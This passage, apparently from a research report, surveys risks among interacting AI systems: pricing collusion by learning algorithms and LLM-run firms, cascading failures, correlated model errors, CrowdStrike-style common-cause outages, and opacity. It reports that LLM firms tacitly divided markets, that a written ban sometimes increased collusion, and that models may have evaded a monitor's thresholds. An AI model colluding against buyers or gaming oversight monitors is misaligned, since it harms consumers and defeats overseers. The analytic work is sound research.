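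Other recent work supports the punishment explanation more strongly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment followed by a return to high prices in every run that reached an equilibrium, so the pattern does not come from averaging many irregular runs. However, that test forced a program to make its most profitable immediate response, and it does not explain why programs in the other experiment also reacted to price rises. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds signs of punishment under some rules for when prices are updated but not under others.

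The disagreement is about why prices stay high. In all these simulations, buyers pay more than they would under competition, whether the programs deter price cuts or have never learned a better strategy.

### Language models in a market for two products

In later experiments, language models ran simulated firms. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used two firms that could both supply the same two products. In each round, the models chose how much of each product to supply, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The models saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes on their plans, but they could not message each other.

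Firms in such a market can collude by taking one product each. Some specialisation is normal if they have different costs, so the researchers calculated how much would occur under competition and measured the excess. One measure was market concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. This is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for two firms with equal shares and about 0.89 for shares of 94% and 6%. Another was how unevenly each firm divided its output between the products. The researchers combined the excesses into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

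The experiment tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the models had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a separate program monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions.

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
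|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5 of 90 (6%) |

The ban had little effect overall, and the average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when they received it. Monitoring reduced the score for all six pairs. Its fines began at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and could reach 100%, so dividing the market was often no longer profitable.

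The score may overstate this improvement, because the researchers calculated it from the same concentration and specialisation that the monitoring program watched for. The models may have learned to stay below the program's thresholds and found other ways to limit competition. The results are also weaker evidence of coordination than the pricing experiments. They show how the firms divided the market, but not whether one firm would retaliate if the other expanded into its product. Two models could each specialise because it was profitable, without trying to sustain a joint arrangement.

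### Coordination and herding

In collective action, unlike interconnection, the members adapt to one another in ways that sustain a joint outcome, and they restore that outcome after a disturbance. They can do both without exchanging messages, so tacit collusion can qualify. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) explains why restoration is useful to colluding sellers: permanent punishment could also deter price cuts, but a single mistake would then end the high prices for good.

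The randomly generated strategies often returned to their earlier prices even though neither had adapted to the other, so restoration by itself is not enough to show cooperation. This makes some existing tests too lenient. For example, *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) forces one program to charge the competitive price and counts a price cut by the other within five periods as support for cooperation.

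An investigator can test whether programs have adapted to each other by giving each one a new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning turned off, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The high prices therefore depended on the particular pair of programs.

Whether those pairs colluded depends on the definition. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) requires collusive strategies to include a punishment for each player who departs from the arrangement, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the trained programs had no such rule. The pairs meet the two conditions for collective action, because their members had adapted to each other and restored the high prices together. This broader definition is more useful to an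 investigator tracing the source of the harm, but a court may also need evidence of an agreement or a threat.

Herding can look like coordination from outside. Suppose ten shops use the same software, which adds 20% to the wholesale cost of each product. Their prices rise and fall together, and if an investigator forces one shop to charge less, it returns to its usual price the next day. But the other nine shops do not react to the cut, and the first returns to its usual price only because its software applies the same 20% markup again. The prices match because the shops share software, without any coordination.

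Members of a herd sometimes react to one another. In the 2010 flash crash, each round of selling by the trading programs pushed prices further from where they had started, whereas colluding programs bring prices back to the level they had been maintaining. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar but harmless case from 2011, in which two pricing bots on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. The bots were plainly linked, but they were not maintaining a price that benefited either seller.

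These differences are much easier to find in a simulation than in a real market, where an investigator can seldom force a seller to change its price or replace its competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite figures from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins then rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. A shared fixed markup would be a poor explanation, since it should have raised margins by similar amounts however many competitors a station had. But we cannot tell from the margins alone how the stations would have responded to a price cut.

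Changing partners may also break up coordination only temporarily. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners but let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods as the new pairs adapted to each other.

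## Failures that spread from one system to another

A failure can spread between systems without any coordination among them, and the worst damage may occur far from the original fault. Sociologists and engineers argued about such failures in power plants and spacecraft long before anyone connected software agents to one another.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators assumed the valve had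 closed. They also misread the water level and reduced the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

Each of these faults was manageable by itself, but Perrow argued that two properties of the plant made them dangerous in combination. The first is interactive complexity, meaning parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to contain a fault.

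A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mix-up in one department can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures mostly follow paths that engineers know. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that such systems will eventually have serious accidents even if their staff are careful. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

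Perrow doubted that extra safety equipment would solve the problem, because it adds parts that can interact. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. He also thought complex interactions and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Staff need freedom to investigate unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires them to follow central rules quickly and exactly.

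### Objections from high-reliability researchers and Leveson

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that a carrier's crew can combine the two kinds of management. The crew follows rank during routine work, but when flight operations become intense, the people with the relevant skills make the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

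Perrow replied that a good safety record does not refute a theory that predicts rare accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan supported him in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of the US nuclear arsenal. Sagan found no accidental nuclear detonations but a series of dangerous near misses, including some that backup safety systems had contributed to. La Porte answered that his group had described how some organisations keep failures rare, and had never claimed that those organisations could prevent every failure. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much good management can achieve. Accident records are unlikely to settle this, because Perrow did not predict how often accidents should happen.

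Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises both sides for confusing safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and software both worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

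Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which engineers should identify the dangerous states a system could enter and build in constraints that prevent them. She and her colleagues argue that Perrow considers redundancy almost the only engineering remedy, although designers can also remove a hazard or loosen coupling. They also doubt that air traffic control is a counterexample to his theory, because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

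A defender of Perrow could reply that engineers can write constraints only for interactions they foresee. This defence is weak for the lander, because engineers knew that the legs could produce a false signal, but it is stronger for software agents, which can create new connections while they run. In the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, for example, the evaluators had meant to assess agents independently, but the agents found and used another agent's public messages.

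### The branching ratio

Perrow treated coupling as a matter of judgment and did not measure it. Nagaraj and Lee calculate one part of it, the branching ratio, with a model from network theory that is also common in the study of epidemics. Suppose each system has links to c others on average, and a failed system passes its failure along each link with probability q. The ratio is then

b = c × q

When b is above 1, let S be the share of all systems that fail in a large outbreak. A system escapes only if no failure reaches it along any of its links. On average, b × S links would bring it a failure, and in a large random network the chance that none does is exp(−bS), where exp is the exponential function. The share that escapes is also 1 − S, so

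S = 1 − exp(−bS)

With four links per system and a 40% chance that a failure passes along each link, b is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. One can solve the equation by first guessing that every system fails, so S = 1. The right-hand side then equals 0.80. Substituting 0.80 for S gives 0.72, the next step gives 0.68, and the values settle at about 0.64. A large outbreak in a network of 1,000 systems would therefore bring down about 640 of them.

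Many failures never become large outbreaks, because the first few systems may happen not to pass them on. In this model, the chance that a failure at a randomly chosen system causes a large outbreak is also S. So 64% of initial failures bring down about 640 systems, and the other 36% stop after a few. The average is about 410 systems, which is not close to either outcome.

If q, the chance of passing on a failure, drops to 20%, b falls to 0.8 and the only solution is S = 0. An initial failure then leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 failures in all, however large the network is. Halving the number of links would have the same effect as halving q.

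| Branching ratio | Share of systems that fail in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 1.0 | No large outbreak |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

Because the share of the network that fails rises steeply once b exceeds 1, small errors in estimating b can be serious. An operator who estimates b at 0.9 would expect about ten failures per incident. If the true value is 1.2, one incident could bring down nearly a third of the network.

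Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that adding links raises the branching ratio, b, only if each new link carries as much influence as the old ones did. If an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, doubling the number of neighbours halves its influence on each, and b stays the same.

Links can also help agents correct mistakes. In an example from Niu and colleagues, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of answering a question correctly, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. An agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right at least 90% of the time. If each link has a 4% chance of passing on an error, b is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and reaches 1 with 25, so a network with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent is both accurate enough and safe from large outbreaks. If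 the chance is 8%, b is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes that the agents make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model.

### Dividing a network into segments

An operator can limit an outbreak by dividing the network into segments with no links between them. Suppose the 1,000 systems form four segments of 250, and b is still 1.6 inside each. A failure that starts in one segment can bring down about 64% of it, which is 160 systems, or 16% of the network. Nagaraj and Lee tested this in a simulation of 4,000 agents with a branching ratio of 2. The largest outbreak from one starting point fell from 80% of the agents with no division to 20% with four segments and 5% with sixteen. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it uses the same assumptions, so it cannot show that real networks behave this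 way.

The 16% cap assumes that every system still has four links on average, all within its own segment. If the operator cuts the links that cross the new boundaries without replacing them, each system keeps only about one of its four, and b falls to 0.4. No large outbreak is then possible, but the operator loses three-quarters of the connections, which were presumably useful.

The cap also holds only when failures start in a single segment. If they start in two segments and spread widely in both, they can bring down 32% of the network, and if they do so in all four, the total is 64% again. An attacker can start failures in several segments at once, and so could a faulty update to software that all four use.

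The model also assumes that any two systems are equally likely to be connected, that every link passes on a failure with the same probability, and that what happens on one link does not affect another, but many real networks have hubs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in two kinds of agent team, each with a supervising agent that coordinates several workers. An error planted in the supervisor reached 100% of the agents in both. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in one team and 9.7% in the other. The average number of links was the same wherever the error started, so a branching ratio based on that average could not have predicted the difference. For a network with a hub, an operator would do better to estimate the spread separately for each starting point.

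Agents can also pass on a failure by persuasion. Suppose a compromised agent asks another to release a payment and gives a plausible reason. The second agent has no technical fault and uses its own legitimate permissions, but it still carries out the harmful act. Nagaraj and Lee add a second set of links for such requests. If each agent can send messages to d others, and each recipient accepts a harmful request with probability p, the combined ratio is

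b = cq + dp

If cq is 0.8 and dp is 0.4, the combined ratio is 1.2 and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents, even though both values are below 1. Dividing the technical network may not help if agents in different segments can still send each other requests. The formula assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure in both ways. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires cq or dp alone to exceed 1.

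### Systems that respond to one another

In the cascade model, a system either fails or does not. Systems can also respond to each other by degrees, as when a trading program sells a little more because others are selling. Suppose each system's own mistakes cost $100 a day on average, and each system also adds a share k of its peers' average harm. The average harm A then has to satisfy

A = $100 + k × A, so A = $100 ÷ (1 − k)

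If each dollar of harm leads to an average of k dollars more, and k is 0.5, then an initial harm of $100 leads to another $50, which leads to $25, and so on, for an average total of $200. The total is the initial harm multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is called the social multiplier. It is 2.5 when k is 0.6 and 10 when k is 0.9.

The multiplier raises the average cost, but Nagaraj and Lee prove that in a very large group it creates no tail risk, meaning the risk of days much worse than average. Suppose 10,000 systems make independent mistakes, and the daily cost for each averages $100 and typically varies by about $100. High and low costs mostly cancel out across the group, so the average cost per system varies by only about $1 from day to day. With k = 0.5, the multiplier doubles both the average and the variation, to $200 and $2. The expected shortfall at 5%, which is the average over the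 worst 5% of days, is then only about $204. The gap between this figure and the $200 average shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If a shared fault hits all the systems at once, their costs no longer cancel out, and the multiplier enlarges the effect of that fault too.

The result changes if k rises under stress. In an illustration by Nagaraj and Lee, put here in dollars, each system's own mistakes cost $150 on average. On 97% of days, k is 0.1 and the average harm is $150 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $167. On the other 3%, the systems are under stress, k rises to 0.6 and the average harm is $150 ÷ 0.4 = $375. The overall average is about $173. The worst 5% of days consist of all the stressed days and some ordinary ones, so the expected shortfall is

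(3 × $375 + 2 × $167) ÷ 5 ≈ $292

This gap of $119 remains no matter how many systems join the group. The systems only need to become more responsive at the same time for their harms to rise together, even if they share no model, supplier or flaw. A shared fault could produce much the same total harm, so an investigator would need an experiment to tell the two explanations apart.

Using different models would not remove this risk, because the illustration already assumes that the systems have nothing in common. Dividing them into groups that respond only to their own members would reduce it, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. The gap falls from $119 to about $23 with 16 groups and $11 with 64. These reductions also require each group to come under stress independently, which is unlikely during a market-wide panic.

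Nagaraj and Lee call the idea that k rises under stress a conjecture. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding task that earlier researchers had given to financial professionals. In this kind of task, each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they were less inclined to copy others. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, however, they began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. This suggests that k depends partly on the operator's instructions. Repeating the experiment with less time or conflicting information could show whether k also depends on stress.

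### Errors passed between language models

Experiments on language models have tested parts of the cascade model. The simplest design is a chain, in which each model passes its output to the next. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions and answers about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as "Strictly Factual" or "For Teenagers". After every rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 answered the ten questions and GPT-4 marked its answers.

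Accuracy fell gradually as the rewrites accumulated. The branching ratio describes this kind of decline poorly because the ratio tracks the spread of one initial failure, while every rewriter in the chain could introduce new errors. The test also could not fully separate false statements from missing ones, since leaving out a date would lower the score just as changing it would.

Niu and colleagues came closer to testing the formula b = cq. They used six agents, all copies of Grok 4.3, and 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent received the correct answer from a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers planted the wrong answer in one agent and sent it to that agent's neighbours with a stated reliability of 0.80. They ran every question on three networks, in which each agent had two, four and five neighbours respectively. For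 12 of the questions, they let the error spread beyond the first neighbours.

| Neighbours per agent | Average number of neighbours that adopted the error | Share of neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that eventually adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The number of agents that adopted the error in the first round rose in proportion to the number of neighbours, as the formula predicts, but the design made this result almost certain. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source with the higher stated reliability. The agents whose private sources had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.78 therefore always adopted the error, the one at 0.80 was unsure, and the other three always rejected it. For this reason, Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of following instructions, not an estimate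 of how often agents adopt one another's spontaneous errors.

The later rounds also show a limit of the model. With four neighbours, the branching ratio was 1.33, and in a large random network an outbreak at that ratio would reach about 45% of the systems. In the experiment, the error reached only a third of the other agents, and adding a fifth neighbour made no difference because the error had already reached every agent that could adopt it. The formula assumes that an error has the same independent chance of crossing each link. If some agents always resist an error and others always accept it, adding links cannot spread it beyond the agents that accept it.

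Xie and colleagues used a more realistic setting, testing six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent in each team an outdated notice about a data source's move and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work. But the researchers put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. A mistake an agent makes while working might spread less easily.

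Later agents in a chain can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains with three language models on questions from ten fields. They scored each answer for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents may have removed correct statements along with unsupported ones.

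The two chain experiments differ in what the later models were given. In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, the agents received the original question and all the earlier answers, while in the news experiment, the models worked from successive versions of an article. Access to the original material may explain why unsupported claims became less common in the first chain while errors built up in the second. But the experiments also used different models and measures, so a fair test would run the same chain with and without the original material.

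## Systems that fail together because they share a component

In a common-cause failure, systems fail together because they share a component, even if they have no links to each other. For example, an outage at a cloud provider can stop many customers' software at once, and a bad update can put the same fault on millions of machines within minutes.

A shared model or shared training data causes joint failures less directly, because a flaw in a model does harm only when the model receives an input that exposes it. A hundred banks could use a model that misreads one rare kind of invoice and never fail together. But if a tax change makes that kind of invoice common, all of them will start making mistakes in the same week. The joint failure requires both the shared flaw and a trigger that reaches all the banks.

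### The common-shock result

Nagaraj and Lee divide the harm from each system into a common part and a part of its own. On any given day, a shock of size M hits all the systems with probability p. The remaining harm varies independently from system to system and averages m. In a very large group, the independent parts cancel out, so the average harm per system is close to M + m on a shock day and m on any other day. The expected shortfall over the worst 1 − t of days therefore tends to

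Mp ÷ (1 − t) + m

provided that p is at most 1 − t. Suppose that M is $100, p is 1%, m is $1 and t is 0.95. Among the worst 5% of days, one in five is a shock day that costs $101 per system, and the other four cost about $1 each. The expected shortfall is ($101 + 4 × $1) ÷ 5 = $21, although the expected loss is only 0.01 × $100 + $1 = $2. If p were above 5%, all of the worst days would be shock days and the expected shortfall would be $101.

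Adding more systems does not lower the $21. It would help if each system suffered its $100 loss independently, on its own 1% of days:

| Number of systems | Expected shortfall, independent losses | Expected shortfall, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $21 |
| 100 | $4.40 | $21 |
| 10,000 | $2.20 | $21 |

These figures assume that the other harm is $1 every day. The expected loss is $2 throughout the table, and a single system behaves the same in both columns. An investigator therefore cannot tell a common shock from independent errors by testing systems one at a time or by looking only at average losses. The two differ only in whether the losses fall on the same days.

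Banks have long used the same mathematics for loans to borrowers who all suffer in the same recession.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

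CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a Falcon detection feature that was designed to take 21 inputs but was given only 20. The mismatch had been on customers' computers for months without causing trouble, because earlier tests and updates accepted any value for the 21st input and Falcon never had to read it. The July update required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

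Each affected computer downloaded the faulty update from CrowdStrike between 04:09 UTC and 05:27 UTC, when the company withdrew it, and no computer passed the fault to another. Windows computers without Falcon kept working, as did Mac and Linux computers with Falcon, and Windows computers with Falcon that were offline for those 78 minutes. These comparisons rule out a general fault in Windows and show that the crash required both the Windows version of Falcon and the new update. Some later disruption did cascade, as when grounded flights left airline crews in the wrong cities.

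### Algorithmic monoculture

Sharing a component can also do harm when nothing breaks. In an "algorithmic monoculture", many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as many farmers may plant the same crop. The usual worry is that one unexpected event will harm them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make decisions worse on average even without such an event, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

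In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The staff make mistakes, but each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely, so it is slightly more accurate: it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the staff. A firm's expected gain, averaged over hiring first and hiring second, is then:

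| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | $124,150 | $122,880 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,660 | $123,580 |

A firm gains more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gains $123,580, less than the $124,150 it would have gained if both had relied on their staff. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If its own staff ranked the remaining candidates instead, they might notice a good one whom the algorithm had ranked last.

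Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions:

1. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is worth more on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
2. The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off. The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its staff. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. By the second condition, the firm is worse off at that accuracy than if both firms used staff. If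 the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms adopt it and are still worse off.

The conditions hold for the kind of ranking error in the example, whatever the candidates are worth, and for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. They do not always hold. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect on the second firm. With 15 candidates and certain other errors, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

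The losses also tend to be small. In the example above, the loss is about 0.5%. Both firms are certain to adopt the algorithm and be worse off for it only if the factor, set at 0.46 in the example, is between about 0.45 and 0.47. A more accurate algorithm would leave both better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

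### How often different language models make the same mistake

Using a different language model from its competitors helps a firm avoid shared failures only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

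Models from the same developer or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models when comparing each one only with models from other developers. One likely reason, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that developers train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models. Two products can therefore share a component even if their makers have never dealt with each other.

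The overlap in models' errors varies greatly between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. For Claude and Gemini alone, it was 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks and a different measure of error, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A different brand name is therefore poor evidence that two models fail independently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a small experiment that a Gemma and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two sizes of Qwen did.

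A second opinion is less useful when it shares the first one's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake.

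Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 firms each picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random, and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable.

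### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two models have nothing in common, but each is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Both models are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Each model scores 50%, so if every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on only 25%.

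Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, and this time allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. (Garg also worked on the earlier study, and Raghavan on the monoculture theorem.)

This correction can hide real overlap, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies the questions it affects as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost independent, but correlation appeared once they added other developers' models for comparison. In the larger collection, models clustered by developer and model family rather than by skill, and Jo and colleagues conclude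 that some of the overlap there is real. They leave the question open for the smaller collection. Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty a minor factor, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions in their data.

Mistakes in the tests may also explain shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and some of the agreement came from faulty questions.

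*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also adjusts for how appealing each wrong answer is. It compares 38 models on ten tests, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. The overlap is therefore probably real but much smaller than the raw figure of 60% suggests.

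Knowing exactly how often each pair of systems fails together is not enough to determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time. More than one arrangement fits these rates. In one, either no system fails or exactly two do, so the three never all fail together. In another, either exactly one system fails or all three do, and all three fail together a quarter of the time.

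Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and a few wrong answers in the marking key would raise the measured rate.

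When systems fail together, the right repair depends on the cause. If a shared flaw caused the failure, replacing the component in some of the systems should stop them from failing together. If the case was too hard for any existing model, switching to another developer's model will not help, and the operator needs a different kind of check, such as human review.

### Securing and repairing a shared component

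Defenders of shared components can reply that one large supplier can afford better testing and security than a thousand small firms, and that one repair reaches every customer. Nagaraj and Lee's model partly supports this. For irreversible harm, the extra tail loss from a common shock is proportional to

g × (1 − c)

where g is the share of systems exposed to the shock and c is the share of the resulting extra failures that the supplier prevents. If all systems use one component and the supplier prevents 90% of those failures, the product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. It is also 0.1 if only a tenth of the systems use a component with no protection. A well-protected component that everyone shares can therefore be as safe as a poorly protected one that few use.

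The reply is less convincing for deliberate attacks. Suppose it costs $1 million to break into a component, and the attacker can steal $100 from each system that uses it. The attack loses money if 5,000 systems use the component but makes $1 million if 20,000 do. Better security raises the attacker's costs, but it has to keep improving as the component spreads.

CrowdStrike, too, could solve only part of its problem with a central fix. It had sent the faulty update to everyone at once, through the channel that normally delivers repairs. Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes protected every computer that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to receive a correction, and staff had to delete the faulty file by hand. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online ten days after the crash.

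CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages. If the July update had gone to only 1% of the 8.5 million computers before the company stopped it, it would have crashed about 85,000. Staged release keeps the benefits of a shared component while limiting how many systems a bad update can reach. It works well for faults that show immediately, such as a crash, but a model that scores loan applications slightly wrong could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

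Using several suppliers helps less than one might expect. Suppose the systems in the earlier example are divided equally between two suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a shock. A shock at one supplier costs $50 per system on average across the whole group, but shocks are about twice as common. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of days stays at $21 with up to five suppliers and falls to about $12 with ten. Over the worst 1% of days, a second supplier reduces the expected shortfall from $101 to $51.50. Reducing g in Nagaraj and Lee's formula is more effective because the formula treats systems taken off the shared component as no longer facing any common shock, whereas customers of a second supplier still face that supplier's failures.

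The suppliers may not be independent either. Reed and colleagues describe how a few major cloud providers supply general AI capabilities that other companies adapt and resell. A firm that pays for a second supplier as a backup may be buying the same model under another name, running in the same data centre.

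## Opacity and hidden operation

People may be unable to understand a system they know about (opacity), or may not know what it is doing at all (hidden operation). Such gaps in knowledge can accompany any source of harm. For example, a firm might pay for a backup without knowing, as its supplier does, that it is the same model under another name.

The same system can be clear to one person, opaque to another and hidden from a third. Engineers may fully understand a flight-control function they wrote, while the regulator who approved it understands only part of it and the pilots don't know it exists. An investigator should establish what each party didn't know before calling a system opaque or hidden.

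### Why people cannot understand a system

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a bank keeps its scoring formula from applicants so that they cannot manipulate their scores. The second is lack of expertise, since most applicants could not read the bank's code even if it were published. The third comes from machine learning itself, because a program may combine thousands of features in ways that do not match human reasoning. Even the expert who built it may then be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

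Supply chains add a fourth form, in which knowledge is split among several firms. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the firm that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when the firm starts using the finished system.

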